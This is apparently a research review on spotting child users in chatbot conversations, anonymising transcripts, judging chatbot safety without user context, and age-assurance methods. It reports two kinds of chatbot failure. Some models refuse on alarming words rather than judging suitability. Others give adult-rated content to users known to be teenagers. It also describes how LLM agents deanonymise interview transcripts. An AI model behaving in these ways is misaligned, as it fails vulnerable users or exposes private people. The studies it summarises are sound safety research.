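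Given a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, found 88% of the minors with a precision of 83%. The researchers then required it to quote the words it relied on, check whose life they described, and weigh signs of childhood against signs of adulthood. With these steps, it found 90% of the minors with a precision of 94%.

As with rare crises, precision would fall on a service with few children. If 50 of every 1,000 users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter procedure would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 59 adults, a precision of 43%. The plain request would have a precision of 21%. The real figures could be better, because most adults are easier to recognise than the ones in this test, or worse, because real children may leave fewer or different clues than generated ones.

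People find the task difficult too. Zhang's team showed 50 adults a set of 40 conversations that included many hard ones. The adults judged 72.6% correctly on average, but only 55% of the borderline cases, barely better than guessing.

A common mistake is to attribute a clue to the wrong person. A mother asking about her son's exam uses the same words as the son, and so does an adult remembering school. Copied homework is especially confusing because when a pupil pastes in an essay question, the style is that of the adult examiner who wrote it. The task itself suggests a pupil, and Zhang and colleagues treat an explicit school task as strong evidence, but a parent or tutor could paste in the same worksheet.

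A detector that relies on short sentences and simple words may mistake adults writing in a second language for children. One that looks for facts such as timetables and parental rules should be less prone to this error. Zhang's team tested only Chinese conversations and left other languages to future work.

Young children often speak to a chatbot instead of typing, but their voices aren't a reliable guide to their age either. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three AI models. The models classified the speaker as above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses. Every model that gave ages put some 5- to 11-year-olds above 18.

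### From a trait to a name

A combination of ordinary facts can identify a writer, even though knowing only that she is about 14 doesn't. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used language models with web search on interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The models linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and so to their authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. The matches couldn't be confirmed because the interviewees' names aren't public.

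To measure how often models could name the right person, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had revealed their identities on Reddit. The five best model setups succeeded in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights succeeded in 15–28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

The researchers then tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. Masking names, places and similar details lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still solved 85% of the interviews. A job description combined with a project and a time period often contains no name to mask. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones cut average accuracy to 34%. But some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors, so realistic fakes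 protect people less well against these models than the hospital studies might suggest.

These people all had a public presence online, so the risk for most users is lower than these figures. A stranger would probably find less about a 14-year-old like Leah, unless Callum's posts about her were public. Her classmates could recognize her from the transcript without searching online.

Models can also reconnect texts that a company has separated. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real people, and that the risk grows with every small detail a user posts. Writing style can also help link texts. In *I Am No One* (2026), software that recognises authors by their writing had an F value of 66 on the original texts, which fell to 26 after a model had rewritten them in a different style. Separating Leah's four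 chats therefore offers limited protection if all four mention the same bus and sound like the same person.

### Rewriting until the guess fails

A model that can find the clues a name remover misses can also help remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) alternate between two models. The first infers the writer's traits and explains which words revealed them, and the second rewrites those words. The process repeats on the new text until the first model can no longer infer the traits or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

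For Leah's message, the first model might answer "a school pupil, because of the phone rule and double maths". The second might then produce this:

> I don't have long to write. I have an early start tomorrow and he'll be on my way there again.

Repeated guessing matters because a text can contain several clues to the same trait. The paper gives the example of someone who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. If only one of those numbers is removed, the age is still easy to work out from the other.

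GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the personal traits in 426 Reddit profiles from the original comments, and 66.3% after ordinary masking. Five rounds of rewriting lowered its accuracy to 41.6%. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a model may guess that someone discussing lipstick is a woman even when the text contains no direct sign of the writer's sex.

Fifty people rated samples of the text. Rewritten comments scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability, against 0.38 for masked ones, and 0.73 against 0.47 for keeping the original meaning. The meaning score fell with more rewriting, from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. The raters were judging whether the text would work as an online comment, and a version of Leah's message that hides her age could easily pass that test.

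Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured more directly how much scrubbing reduces the usefulness of transcripts for research. They scrubbed 53 of the Anthropic interviews that models had already matched to people, using different methods, and had three models with web search try to identify the interviewees again. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each person's background with things that person had said, and counted how many pairs a reader could still recover.

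| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Pairs still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting, as in Staab's study | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA uses web search to find which details could identify the writer, then replaces only the risky passages. Random word replacement based on differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee of protection, but at the strictest setting it left nothing useful. *I Am No One* likewise found that adding enough noise for strict privacy made text almost unreadable.

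One version of AURA kept 95% of the facts about what interviewees had said but only 75% of the facts about who they were. Applied to chats, the method would probably keep evidence of a user's distress better than evidence that the user is a child.

Smaller models may be worse at rewriting. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting can destroy a text's usefulness when the models are small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. Staab's team was more optimistic, since all the local models in the 2024 study beat ordinary masking. How well small models work matters for sensitive chats, because using a larger model often means sending the unscrubbed text to another company.

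### Can text show a child without showing which child?

These results create a dilemma for anyone who wants anonymous chats that can still help protect children. Leah's message may fail the EDPB's No Inference test if a model can infer from it that the writer is a child. The message may pass if a rewriter removes every clue to her age, but then nobody can tell that a child needs help.

Even indirect clues are worth keeping. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compared chatbots' answers to the same questions when the chatbots were given no clues to the child's age, indirect clues, or the age itself. Indirect clues improved the answers about half as much as stating the age did.

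The dilemma is weaker than it looks because the test covers only conclusions about one identifiable person, and "under 18" describes many people. Suppose a service has a million users and 5% are minors. Knowing that a writer is under 18 leaves 50,000 candidates. If half of them are girls and their ages are spread evenly from 13 to 17, knowing that the writer is a 14-year-old girl still leaves 5,000. Also knowing her school might narrow this to a few dozen, and the story about Callum might narrow it to one.

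So a rewriter could remove the details that narrow the group and keep the one that matters for protection:

> My parents limit my phone time so I have to be quick. I have lessons in the morning and he'll be on my way there again.

This version still sounds like a child, but thousands of children could have written it. Some evidence suggests that rewriting can remove what identifies a person while keeping signs of the group they belong to. After three rounds of rewriting in Staab's 2024 study, GPT-4 could infer the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%, although the rewriter was trying to hide both. One version of AURA had no fixed list of traits to hide and removed only what seemed likely to identify the person. Models re-identified 2 to 7 of its 53 interviews, about as few as when age was always on the list. Neither study checked whether a reader could still recognise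 a child, and adults in professional jobs are a poor test of that.

Keeping "under 18" in a record is safe only if the rest of the record is vague enough. The EDPB treats a whole dataset as personal if even one person in it remains identifiable and nobody handles that part separately, so a low average success rate for attackers doesn't make the dataset anonymous. The board counts an inference only if it is reliable enough to act on. A dataset therefore doesn't fail the test just because an attacker has guessed one employee's salary correctly without being able to tell which guess is right. This requirement is less reassuring than it used to be, because models' confidence ratings can now help an attacker pick out the correct guesses. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that models had marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest setups with web search.

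The exception also doesn't help a company that wants to protect Leah herself, because the company can still identify her account. But outside researchers who receive a single vague chat, with no way to trace it to her, could study what troubles children and which phrases signal danger. The company could then look for those phrases in live chats. The EDPB describes a similar case, in which a bank learns from anonymous loan records and applies what it learned to a new customer without turning the old records into personal data.

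A company could also estimate the user's age band from the original chat, attach it as a label, and then remove every clue to age from the text. Reviewers would still see that the user may be a child, with less risk that a stray detail identifies them. But the label would carry over the detector's mistakes. In Zhang's test, the plain request missed 12% of the minors, and once the clues had been removed, no reviewer could tell that a chat labelled "adult" had come from a child.

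## Judging a conversation without knowing who the user is

A reviewer who doesn't know a user's age or health can also misjudge the chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot suggests eating slightly less, walking more, weighing themselves once or twice a week and measuring their waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes how the regular weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer mentions disordered eating only in its last line, which advises anyone with a history of it to see a professional.

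A context-blind reviewer, who sees only the question and the answer and has no information about the user's age, health or circumstances, would probably approve the answer.

### Removed details and details never given

The girl's question never mentioned her age or her illness, so de-identification did not hide them. If she had written "I'm 17 and just finished treatment for anorexia" and software had masked both facts, the reviewer would know just as little, but the company could fix that by masking less or by judging the chat before masking it. When the user never typed the facts, the chatbot has to ask for them, or the company has to rely on clues in the writing or on what it knows about the account.

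Researchers could measure the two losses separately by scoring each chat after de-identification, in its original form, and with a full description of the user. The difference between the first two scores would show the effect of removing identity, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of what the user had left out. None of the studies below took all three measurements, so a large effect in one of them is not necessarily due to de-identification.

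### The same answers, judged with and without a profile

Kempermann's team measured the effect of what users leave out. The researchers used language models to draft questions without personal details, based on 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, and chose 48 of the questions. One was how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Each profile listed 14 facts, including age, income, health and family situation.

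GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 judged each answer for a generic user and then for specific users whose profiles it could read. It rated the likelihood and severity of harm and how well the answer's warnings guarded against it. Based on these ratings, it gave a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ranges below cover the average scores of the three chatbots.

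| What the judge knew | Health answers | Money answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Profile of a user with low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Profile of a user with medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| Profile of a highly vulnerable user | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The context-blind judge in effect scored the answers for an average person, so its scores were slightly too low for people with few problems and much too high for people with many.

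The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The instructions allowed the judge to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the other rules suggested, and users with low vulnerability one point higher. This adjustment could explain the whole rise in the low group and about half of the two-point drop in the high group. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and the users were invented, with only three for each vulnerability level and topic.

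One of the two cases the paper describes in full is debatable, too. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The researchers fault the chatbot for suggesting a savings account that pays about 4% when the interest on his debt is more than 20%. If he inherited $3,000, keeping it in the account for a year instead of paying down the debt would cost him about $480. But the chatbot suggested the account as a place to keep the money while he decided, and its next step included paying off high-interest debt.

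### Does it help if users describe themselves?

Users might close the gap by saying more about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study. For each topic, ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The researchers added the top one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers.

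With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from the judge without a profile. It made no significant difference whose ranking the researchers used, because the two top-five lists were so similar, with an average of 4.5 facts in common for health topics and 3.75 for money. Users would therefore have named mostly the right facts, but either five were too few or the chatbots made too little use of them. This assumes that people would disclose what they say they would.

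The remaining gap is clearer for health than for money. When the five facts came from the professionals' list, the gap was 1.3 to 1.4 points for health and 0.7 to 0.9 for money. The money gap is smaller than the one point that the judge's instructions allowed.

Thorough de-identification removes the same facts that users would volunteer. For questions about diet, the users' top five were age, health, gender, family situation and income, all indirect identifiers. If software masked these facts after the chat, the chatbot's answer would still reflect them, but a reviewer could no longer tell why the answer was so cautious or whether it was cautious enough.

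*CAPID* (2026) gives an example of this kind of loss. A warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain asks how to feel less tired after long shifts, and ordinary masking turns the user into "a [OCCUPATION] with [HEALTH]". The researchers instead kept the details that mattered to the question and masked the rest, such as location. A model's answers stayed more useful with this method than with existing tools. However, the texts were synthetic, and a model judged the answers for usefulness, not safety.

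### Facts from earlier chats

People often mention an illness in one chat and ask a risky question in another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, tested how much this matters in real conversations. They reused the donated histories from their general study of ChatGPT use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which kept each user's chats linked. A model listed lasting facts relevant to health from a user's earlier chats, such as illnesses, habits and family conflicts, without naming anyone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 5,657 health conversations with and without these lists, using a lightly adapted version of Kempermann's instructions.

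The judge gave 29.3% of the conversations a high-risk score of 3 or lower without the lists, and 44.9% with them. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable became high-risk. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk conversations, depending on the country, became acceptable, typically because the user did not face the danger that the judge had assumed.

The biggest changes were in fitness conversations, a topic that looks harmless, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. In one fitness conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy strength exercises, and the score fell from 6 to 1 once the judge knew that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. In a conversation about emotional wellbeing, the score for advice on growing closer to a relative fell from 7 to 1 because that relative had abused the user in childhood.

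These users had disclosed the relevant facts, so a company that cut the link between their chats would itself cause this loss. Pseudonymisation would avoid it by keeping the chats linked, although linked records make users easier to single out.

The one-point rule in the judge's instructions can't fully explain the drop. It applied only to the overall score, yet the study's three underlying ratings also moved towards more risk in all four countries. The judge was also instructed to assess whether each part of the profile added risk, which may have made it more likely to find some. Giving the judge a stranger's profile would show how much of the drop comes from that instruction, but neither study reports trying it.

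The result may not hold for all health chats, because conversations with a usable history were riskier than average even before the judge saw the lists. One researcher read 128 conversations that the context-blind judge had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in each, but the paper reports no similar check of conversations rated high-risk only when the judge had the lists. The study also can't show what happens with children, because its youngest age group was 18 to 25.

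Of the three ratings, the severity of harm changed least and its likelihood changed most. A reviewer who doesn't know the user's context can therefore judge fairly well how severe the harm from some advice could be, but not how likely this user is to suffer it. The detector in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) has a similar limit. It reads only the chatbot's replies, partly to protect privacy, and the paper warns against using it to judge specific users or conversations.

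### When an age changes the meaning

Sometimes a single number shows that a message is dangerous. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 people who work with young people in vulnerable situations, including social workers, educators and therapists. Each read two or three invented messages from children, with two real chatbot answers to each message. Three of the messages in the study state an age that changes how an adult should respond:

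| Message with the ages | Message with the ages masked |
|---|---|
| A 14-year-old wants gift ideas for a boyfriend who is about to turn 33 | Someone wants gift ideas for a boyfriend's birthday |
| A 12-year-old with little food at home asks how to take some from a shop | Someone short of food asks about shoplifting |
| A 14-year-old and a 16-year-old want to have a baby | A couple want to have a baby |

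The experts saw the messages with the ages included. A tool that followed the US hospital rules would also keep the ages, but a stricter tool would remove them, hiding possible sexual abuse in the first message and possible neglect in the second. Some clues would remain, such as the word "only" before the 14-year-old's age, but they are much weaker.

One chatbot recognised the danger in the message about the boyfriend, while the other only helped with the gift. An expert called the second answer "totally dismissive of the underlying concern". If the ages were masked, a reviewer would probably prefer that answer, because there would seem to be no reason for a warning about the relationship.

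The experts also lacked facts that were never in the transcripts. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one expert thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. Whether the advice is good depends on what the mother is like, and a short message rarely includes enough about her to judge. Experts can therefore disagree about what is safe even when they have the complete transcript.

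The interviews don't show how often chatbots fail, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of answers that differed. All the experts worked in the United States, and the main analysis covered single messages rather than long conversations.

Other tests apply different standards to different ages. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, draws on earlier evidence that some material harms minors but not adults, so tests designed around adults miss it. *GrandGuard* (2026) tells its raters that a request can be safe for a younger or healthier person but risky for an older adult.

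### Chatbots that know the age and ignore it

Telling a chatbot the user's age does not guarantee a suitable answer. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager, then asked 43 questions about openly risky subjects, such as which e-cigarette to buy, and 75 ordinary questions about what to watch. All six models gave unsuitable answers more often to the ordinary questions, by 15 to 80 percentage points, although the smallest difference was not statistically significant. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the risky questions but answered 80% of the ordinary ones unsuitably, often by recommending films and series rated for adults.

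The researchers then added the word "explicit" or "naughty" to the requests for films and series. Five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable answers, mostly because they refused more often. This suggests that the models were responding partly to alarming words rather than to what suits a teenager. The evidence is not conclusive, since asking for an "explicit" film is a different and more serious request. Another limitation is that a model judged the answers, although three different models agreed on 85% of a sample.

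A reviewer who doesn't know the user's age can't see this kind of failure. A list of popular series for adults looks like a good answer unless the record shows that the chatbot had information that the user was a teenager. Keeping an age band in the transcript would therefore help a company check its chatbot, even if the chatbot already had that information.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that older models also mostly failed to respond safely, even when given a user's profile. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a user's history can even make a model less careful, leading it to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

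### Asking the user

When a user leaves out an important fact, the chatbot can ask for it, but chatbots rarely do. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 5,181 scenarios, each combining a photo, a question and a hidden user profile. In one example, the photo shows baklava and the user may have a nut allergy. The models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases instead of asking for more information.

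Without the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas, and all of them did substantially better with it. The low scores are partly due to the test's design. The researchers chose profiles that would make ordinary advice risky, and one of the five parts of the score measured how well the advice fitted the user, which is hard to get right without knowing anything about them. The finding that models seldom ask doesn't depend on the scoring.

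Most of the experts in Cha's study wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, but some worried about privacy. One disliked a chatbot asking where the child lived, because a child may not realise how much is safe to reveal. Any answer would also be in the transcript, and software might later remove it or miss it.

Another expert suggested explaining what applies at each age and letting the user find the right part, instead of asking their age. The same approach could work for illnesses. The answer about losing weight could have opened by telling anyone under 18 or recovering from an eating disorder not to follow the plan and to speak to a doctor. The girl could then have read the warning before the advice without revealing anything about herself, and a context-blind reviewer could have checked that it was there.

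## Telling whether an account belongs to a child

A chatbot company can estimate a user's age without asking for it in the conversation, because an account contains evidence that no single chat does. Someone who sends no messages from nine to three every weekday in term time, then asks about photosynthesis afterwards, is probably at school. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used such evidence to decide which users get a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

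### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a planned system that would sort users into over and under 18, and acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes have difficulty determining age. Four months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout and explained how the system works.

Users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get the extra protections automatically. For everyone else, a model estimates whether the account likely belongs to a minor, based on how long the account has existed, the user's usual active hours, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general conversation topics as a signal. Neither document gives the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell whether a false birth year outweighs months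 of homework questions.

If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to several kinds of content:

- graphic violence
- viral challenges that could lead minors to do something dangerous
- sexual, romantic or violent role-play
- depictions of self-harm
- extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming

OpenAI says it also defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

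In August 2026, OpenAI expanded these restrictions into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in it if they state an age of 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot is not supposed to call itself a teenager's friend or suggest that it has feelings, and that it reminds teenagers more often to take a break.

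OpenAI's prediction can change, and according to the help page an account may move into teen mode even if its owner has used the adult version before and gave an adult's date of birth. The owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can do this through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age, so a child who borrows a parent's verified account could apparently stay in the adult version permanently.

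### What a separated transcript loses

Almost all of this evidence belongs to the account, not the text. If a company cuts Leah's latest message from her account, this is what happens to each signal:

| Signal | In Leah's account | In the separated transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the account | Five weeks | Gone |
| Usual hours of activity | A record of every visit, including one at 2.40 a.m. on a Tuesday | One time at most |
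| Use over time | Four chats about Callum | Gone |
| Stated age | 27 | Gone, though "I'm 14" stays in the text unless someone masks it |
| General topics | School, bullying and sleep, over several chats | The topics of one chat |

Keeping the time of a single message would not help much in telling whether a child sent it. A message sent at 2.40 a.m. could come from a teenager, a nurse on a night shift or the parent of a newborn. A pattern across weeks can suggest a school timetable, but an analyst needs many message times from the same account to see one. Those times can also identify a user, because someone who knows when that user was online could look for the matching record.

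So a company that wants to use these signals has to estimate age before it separates the transcript from the account. Anyone working later from the cleaned copy has to guess age from the writing alone, which is a different and often harder task.

In Leah's case little is lost, because her account gives a false age and is too new to show much of a pattern.

### How many people each error affects

The system can mistake a child for an adult, or an adult for a child. The first error has one reported rate, from a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*: the technology "at one point" mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Journal also reported that around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such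 system would ever be completely foolproof.

The evidence on adults mistaken for children is only anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in teen mode but gives no count. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, who complained in August 2026 that OpenAI had not published how often it mistakes adults for children or children for adults.

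We can still work out what different rates would mean. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. Suppose it has exactly a billion users, 100 million of them minors and 900 million adults. If the system misses 12% of the minors, 12 million children get the adult version and 88 million get teen mode. The adult error rates below are hypothetical.

| Adults taken for minors | Adults in teen mode | Share of teen-mode accounts that belong to adults |
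|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 12% | 108 million | 55% |

If the system mistook 5% of adults for children, it would inconvenience nearly four adults for every child it missed.

The 12 million figure may be too high. The 12% is from an earlier version of the system, and the reports don't make clear which minors it covers. OpenAI needs a prediction only for minors who didn't give their real age. If half of the 100 million gave their real age, and the system missed 12% of the rest, 6 million would get the adult version.

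The two rates also depend on each other. A more cautious setting correctly identifies more children but also wrongly restricts more adults, the same tradeoff as in the software that cleans medical notes. OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when unsure is a cautious setting, at least on paper.

The acceptable number of children mistaken for adults depends on what the adult version offers. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic conversations, and at the reported error rate, millions of minors could have gained access to them. The Decoder reports that the company postponed the launch indefinitely but insisted it would still happen.

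### A week of pretending to be 13

The most detailed public test of the system is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19, then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned relying on their parents for lifts and permission.

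None of the accounts moved into teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and in middle school. The chatbot used the stated age to word its answers, with one reply beginning, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). But the account's settings still treated the user as an adult. The institute worries that parents who see such replies will assume the protections are on.

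*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some added content protections, though weaker than those in teen mode. A seven-day test can't show what would have happened on day 14.

There are decent reasons not to act on one sentence. "I'm 13" could come from a novelist trying out a character or a younger brother who has borrowed the laptop. Those reasons are weaker when someone repeats the age across several chats and also asks about locker combinations. Two weeks is also a long time for a child in trouble. If Leah's account had opened on the day she first wrote about Callum, she could have had several of these conversations before the system had any estimate of her age.

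The test doesn't give an error rate, because the institute used only "several" accounts and people posing as children may leave different traces from real children. But it suggests that 12% is the wrong figure for new accounts. If the system missed 12% of minors independently of one another, it would miss three out of three only about 0.2% of the time (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12). More likely, the miss rate is close to 100% in the first days and falls as evidence builds up. A published miss rate would therefore be more useful if it came with how long the accounts had existed.

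The Youth AI Safety Institute isn't neutral, since Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protections. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute also takes money from some of the companies it assesses, though the institute says it keeps full editorial control. OpenAI disputed much of the wider assessment but said its age prediction system was working as designed.

OpenAI's rivals aren't necessarily better at identifying teenagers. Common Sense Media found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, does not effectively identify them at all.

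### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has no teen mode. Users must be 18 or over, and confirm that they are when they open an account. According to a post Anthropic published in late 2025, when a user says in a conversation that they are under 18, classifiers (small AI models that scan chats) flag this for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

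Anthropic also said in the post that it was developing another classifier for subtler signs that a user might be underage, but gave no launch date or error rates. heise online's *Youth protection* describes the plan as blocking accounts on suspicion, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic promises to disable only accounts confirmed to belong to minors, and doesn't explain what would count as confirmation if a user had never mentioned an age.

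OpenAI's method relies mainly on account signals, which are lost when someone separates a transcript from its account, even if the text is unchanged. Anthropic's published method uses the text of the conversation, so it could still work on a separated transcript, but not after software had replaced "I'm 14" with "I'm [AGE]". A company that removed both the account link and the stated ages would disable both methods on the cleaned copy.

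Mistaking an adult for a teenager harms the user more at Anthropic, where the adult could lose the account, than at OpenAI, where the adult can still use the chatbot. That is a good reason for Anthropic to require stronger evidence, but doing so means it will miss more children.

The rule also gives children a reason to hide their age. Once they learn that typing "I'm 14" can end an account, some will stop doing it, and the clearest sign of a child's account will become rarer. Worse, a child in Leah's position might lose her account just after asking for help. Anthropic says it excludes minors because younger users face a higher risk of harm from conversations with chatbots, which is plausible. But excluding them doesn't help those who get in anyway, unless the company also responds to what they have written.

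### Four ways to check an age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Most of the debate is about four approaches, and OpenAI already combines three of them.

**Documents.** A user uploads a passport or driving licence, and often a selfie to show that the document is theirs. Persona requires the full name, date of birth and photo to be visible, but lets users cover the document number. The date of birth is exact, so most errors come from forged or borrowed documents. The method shuts out adults without a valid photo ID. It also works poorly for proving that someone is 13 or 16, because many teenagers don't have these documents.

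A leak of ID documents is serious because it ties a real name to an account, and possibly to everything that person has told a chatbot. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside customer-support firm. The firm had used the photos to review appeals about age, the same kind of appeal an adult would make to get out of teen mode. Deleting the files early limits the damage. If a verifier handled 100,000 checks a day and deleted each file after seven days, a break-in would expose up to 700,000 people instead of everyone it had ever checked.

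Software can estimate a person's age from a selfie, without a name. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six such programs. On visa photos, the most accurate one was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years in a similar test in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

An average error of three years is too large to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services therefore add a margin, for example by accepting only people who look at least 25. Few 16-year-olds would pass, but many people aged 18 to 24 would fail and need to show a document. Without a margin, a selfie test that judged a 17-year-old in teen mode to be 19 could make the error permanent, because OpenAI would then stop predicting that user's age.

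The method also shuts out people without a working camera. A leaked selfie has no name on it, but search tools can sometimes match a face to a name, and people can't change their faces as they would a password.

OpenAI's age prediction uses **behavioural inference**. Its great practical advantage is that most users don't have to do anything, and it can also correct a false birth year. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* calls it a useful indicator but not a foolproof safeguard, since a judgement that someone is probably an adult can be wrong.

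Age prediction works worst for new accounts, and heise online pointed out before the rollout that people who use ChatGPT without logging in got no teen measures. The adults it misjudges are probably those whose use resembles a teenager's, such as teachers preparing lessons or parents helping with homework. TechRadar suspects that new accounts and late-night use also make adults more likely to be mistaken for teenagers, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it uses either signal. A leak would reveal an age estimate and possibly the record of activity behind it, which OpenAI may well have kept even without age prediction.

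**Proofs that reveal only "over 18".** A trusted body, such as a government agency or a bank, checks someone's date of birth once and puts a signed digital certificate on their phone. When a website requires proof of age, the phone sends a signed "yes". The website can verify the signature but doesn't receive the person's name or birth date. Some versions use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so that two websites can't match their records to identify a shared visitor. In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for a similar app.

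The answer is as accurate as the original check if the person holding the phone is the one who was checked. People without a smartphone or an accepted ID can't use this method. A breach of the website would expose only a list of "yes" answers, though the body that issued the certificates may still hold birth dates.

This is the best of the four for privacy, but it is designed to let adults in, so it doesn't identify children. An account without proof of age may belong to a 14-year-old, an adult without a passport, or someone who objects to proving their age. A company could put all of them in the restricted version, but it still wouldn't know which account was Leah's.

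### What the law asks for

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 such accounts there. Platforms may ask for government ID but must also offer another way to prove age. Earlier in 2025, a government-commissioned trial had concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, and that no single method suited every case. The social media law does not target chatbots like ChatGPT, but in March 2026 separate industry codes extended age checks to AI companions that can produce sexual or self-harm content.

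Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods such as document checks, facial age estimation and checks through banks or credit cards, but not a box that users tick to confirm their age. Its 2025 guidance doesn't list predicting age from chats as an example, though the list is not exhaustive. The Act, as passed in 2023, covers only some chatbots, such as those that search the web or can generate pornography.

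EU law is more cautious about collecting data. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy and safety, but explicitly does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend strict age verification for pornography and gambling, and accept age estimates for some lower risks.

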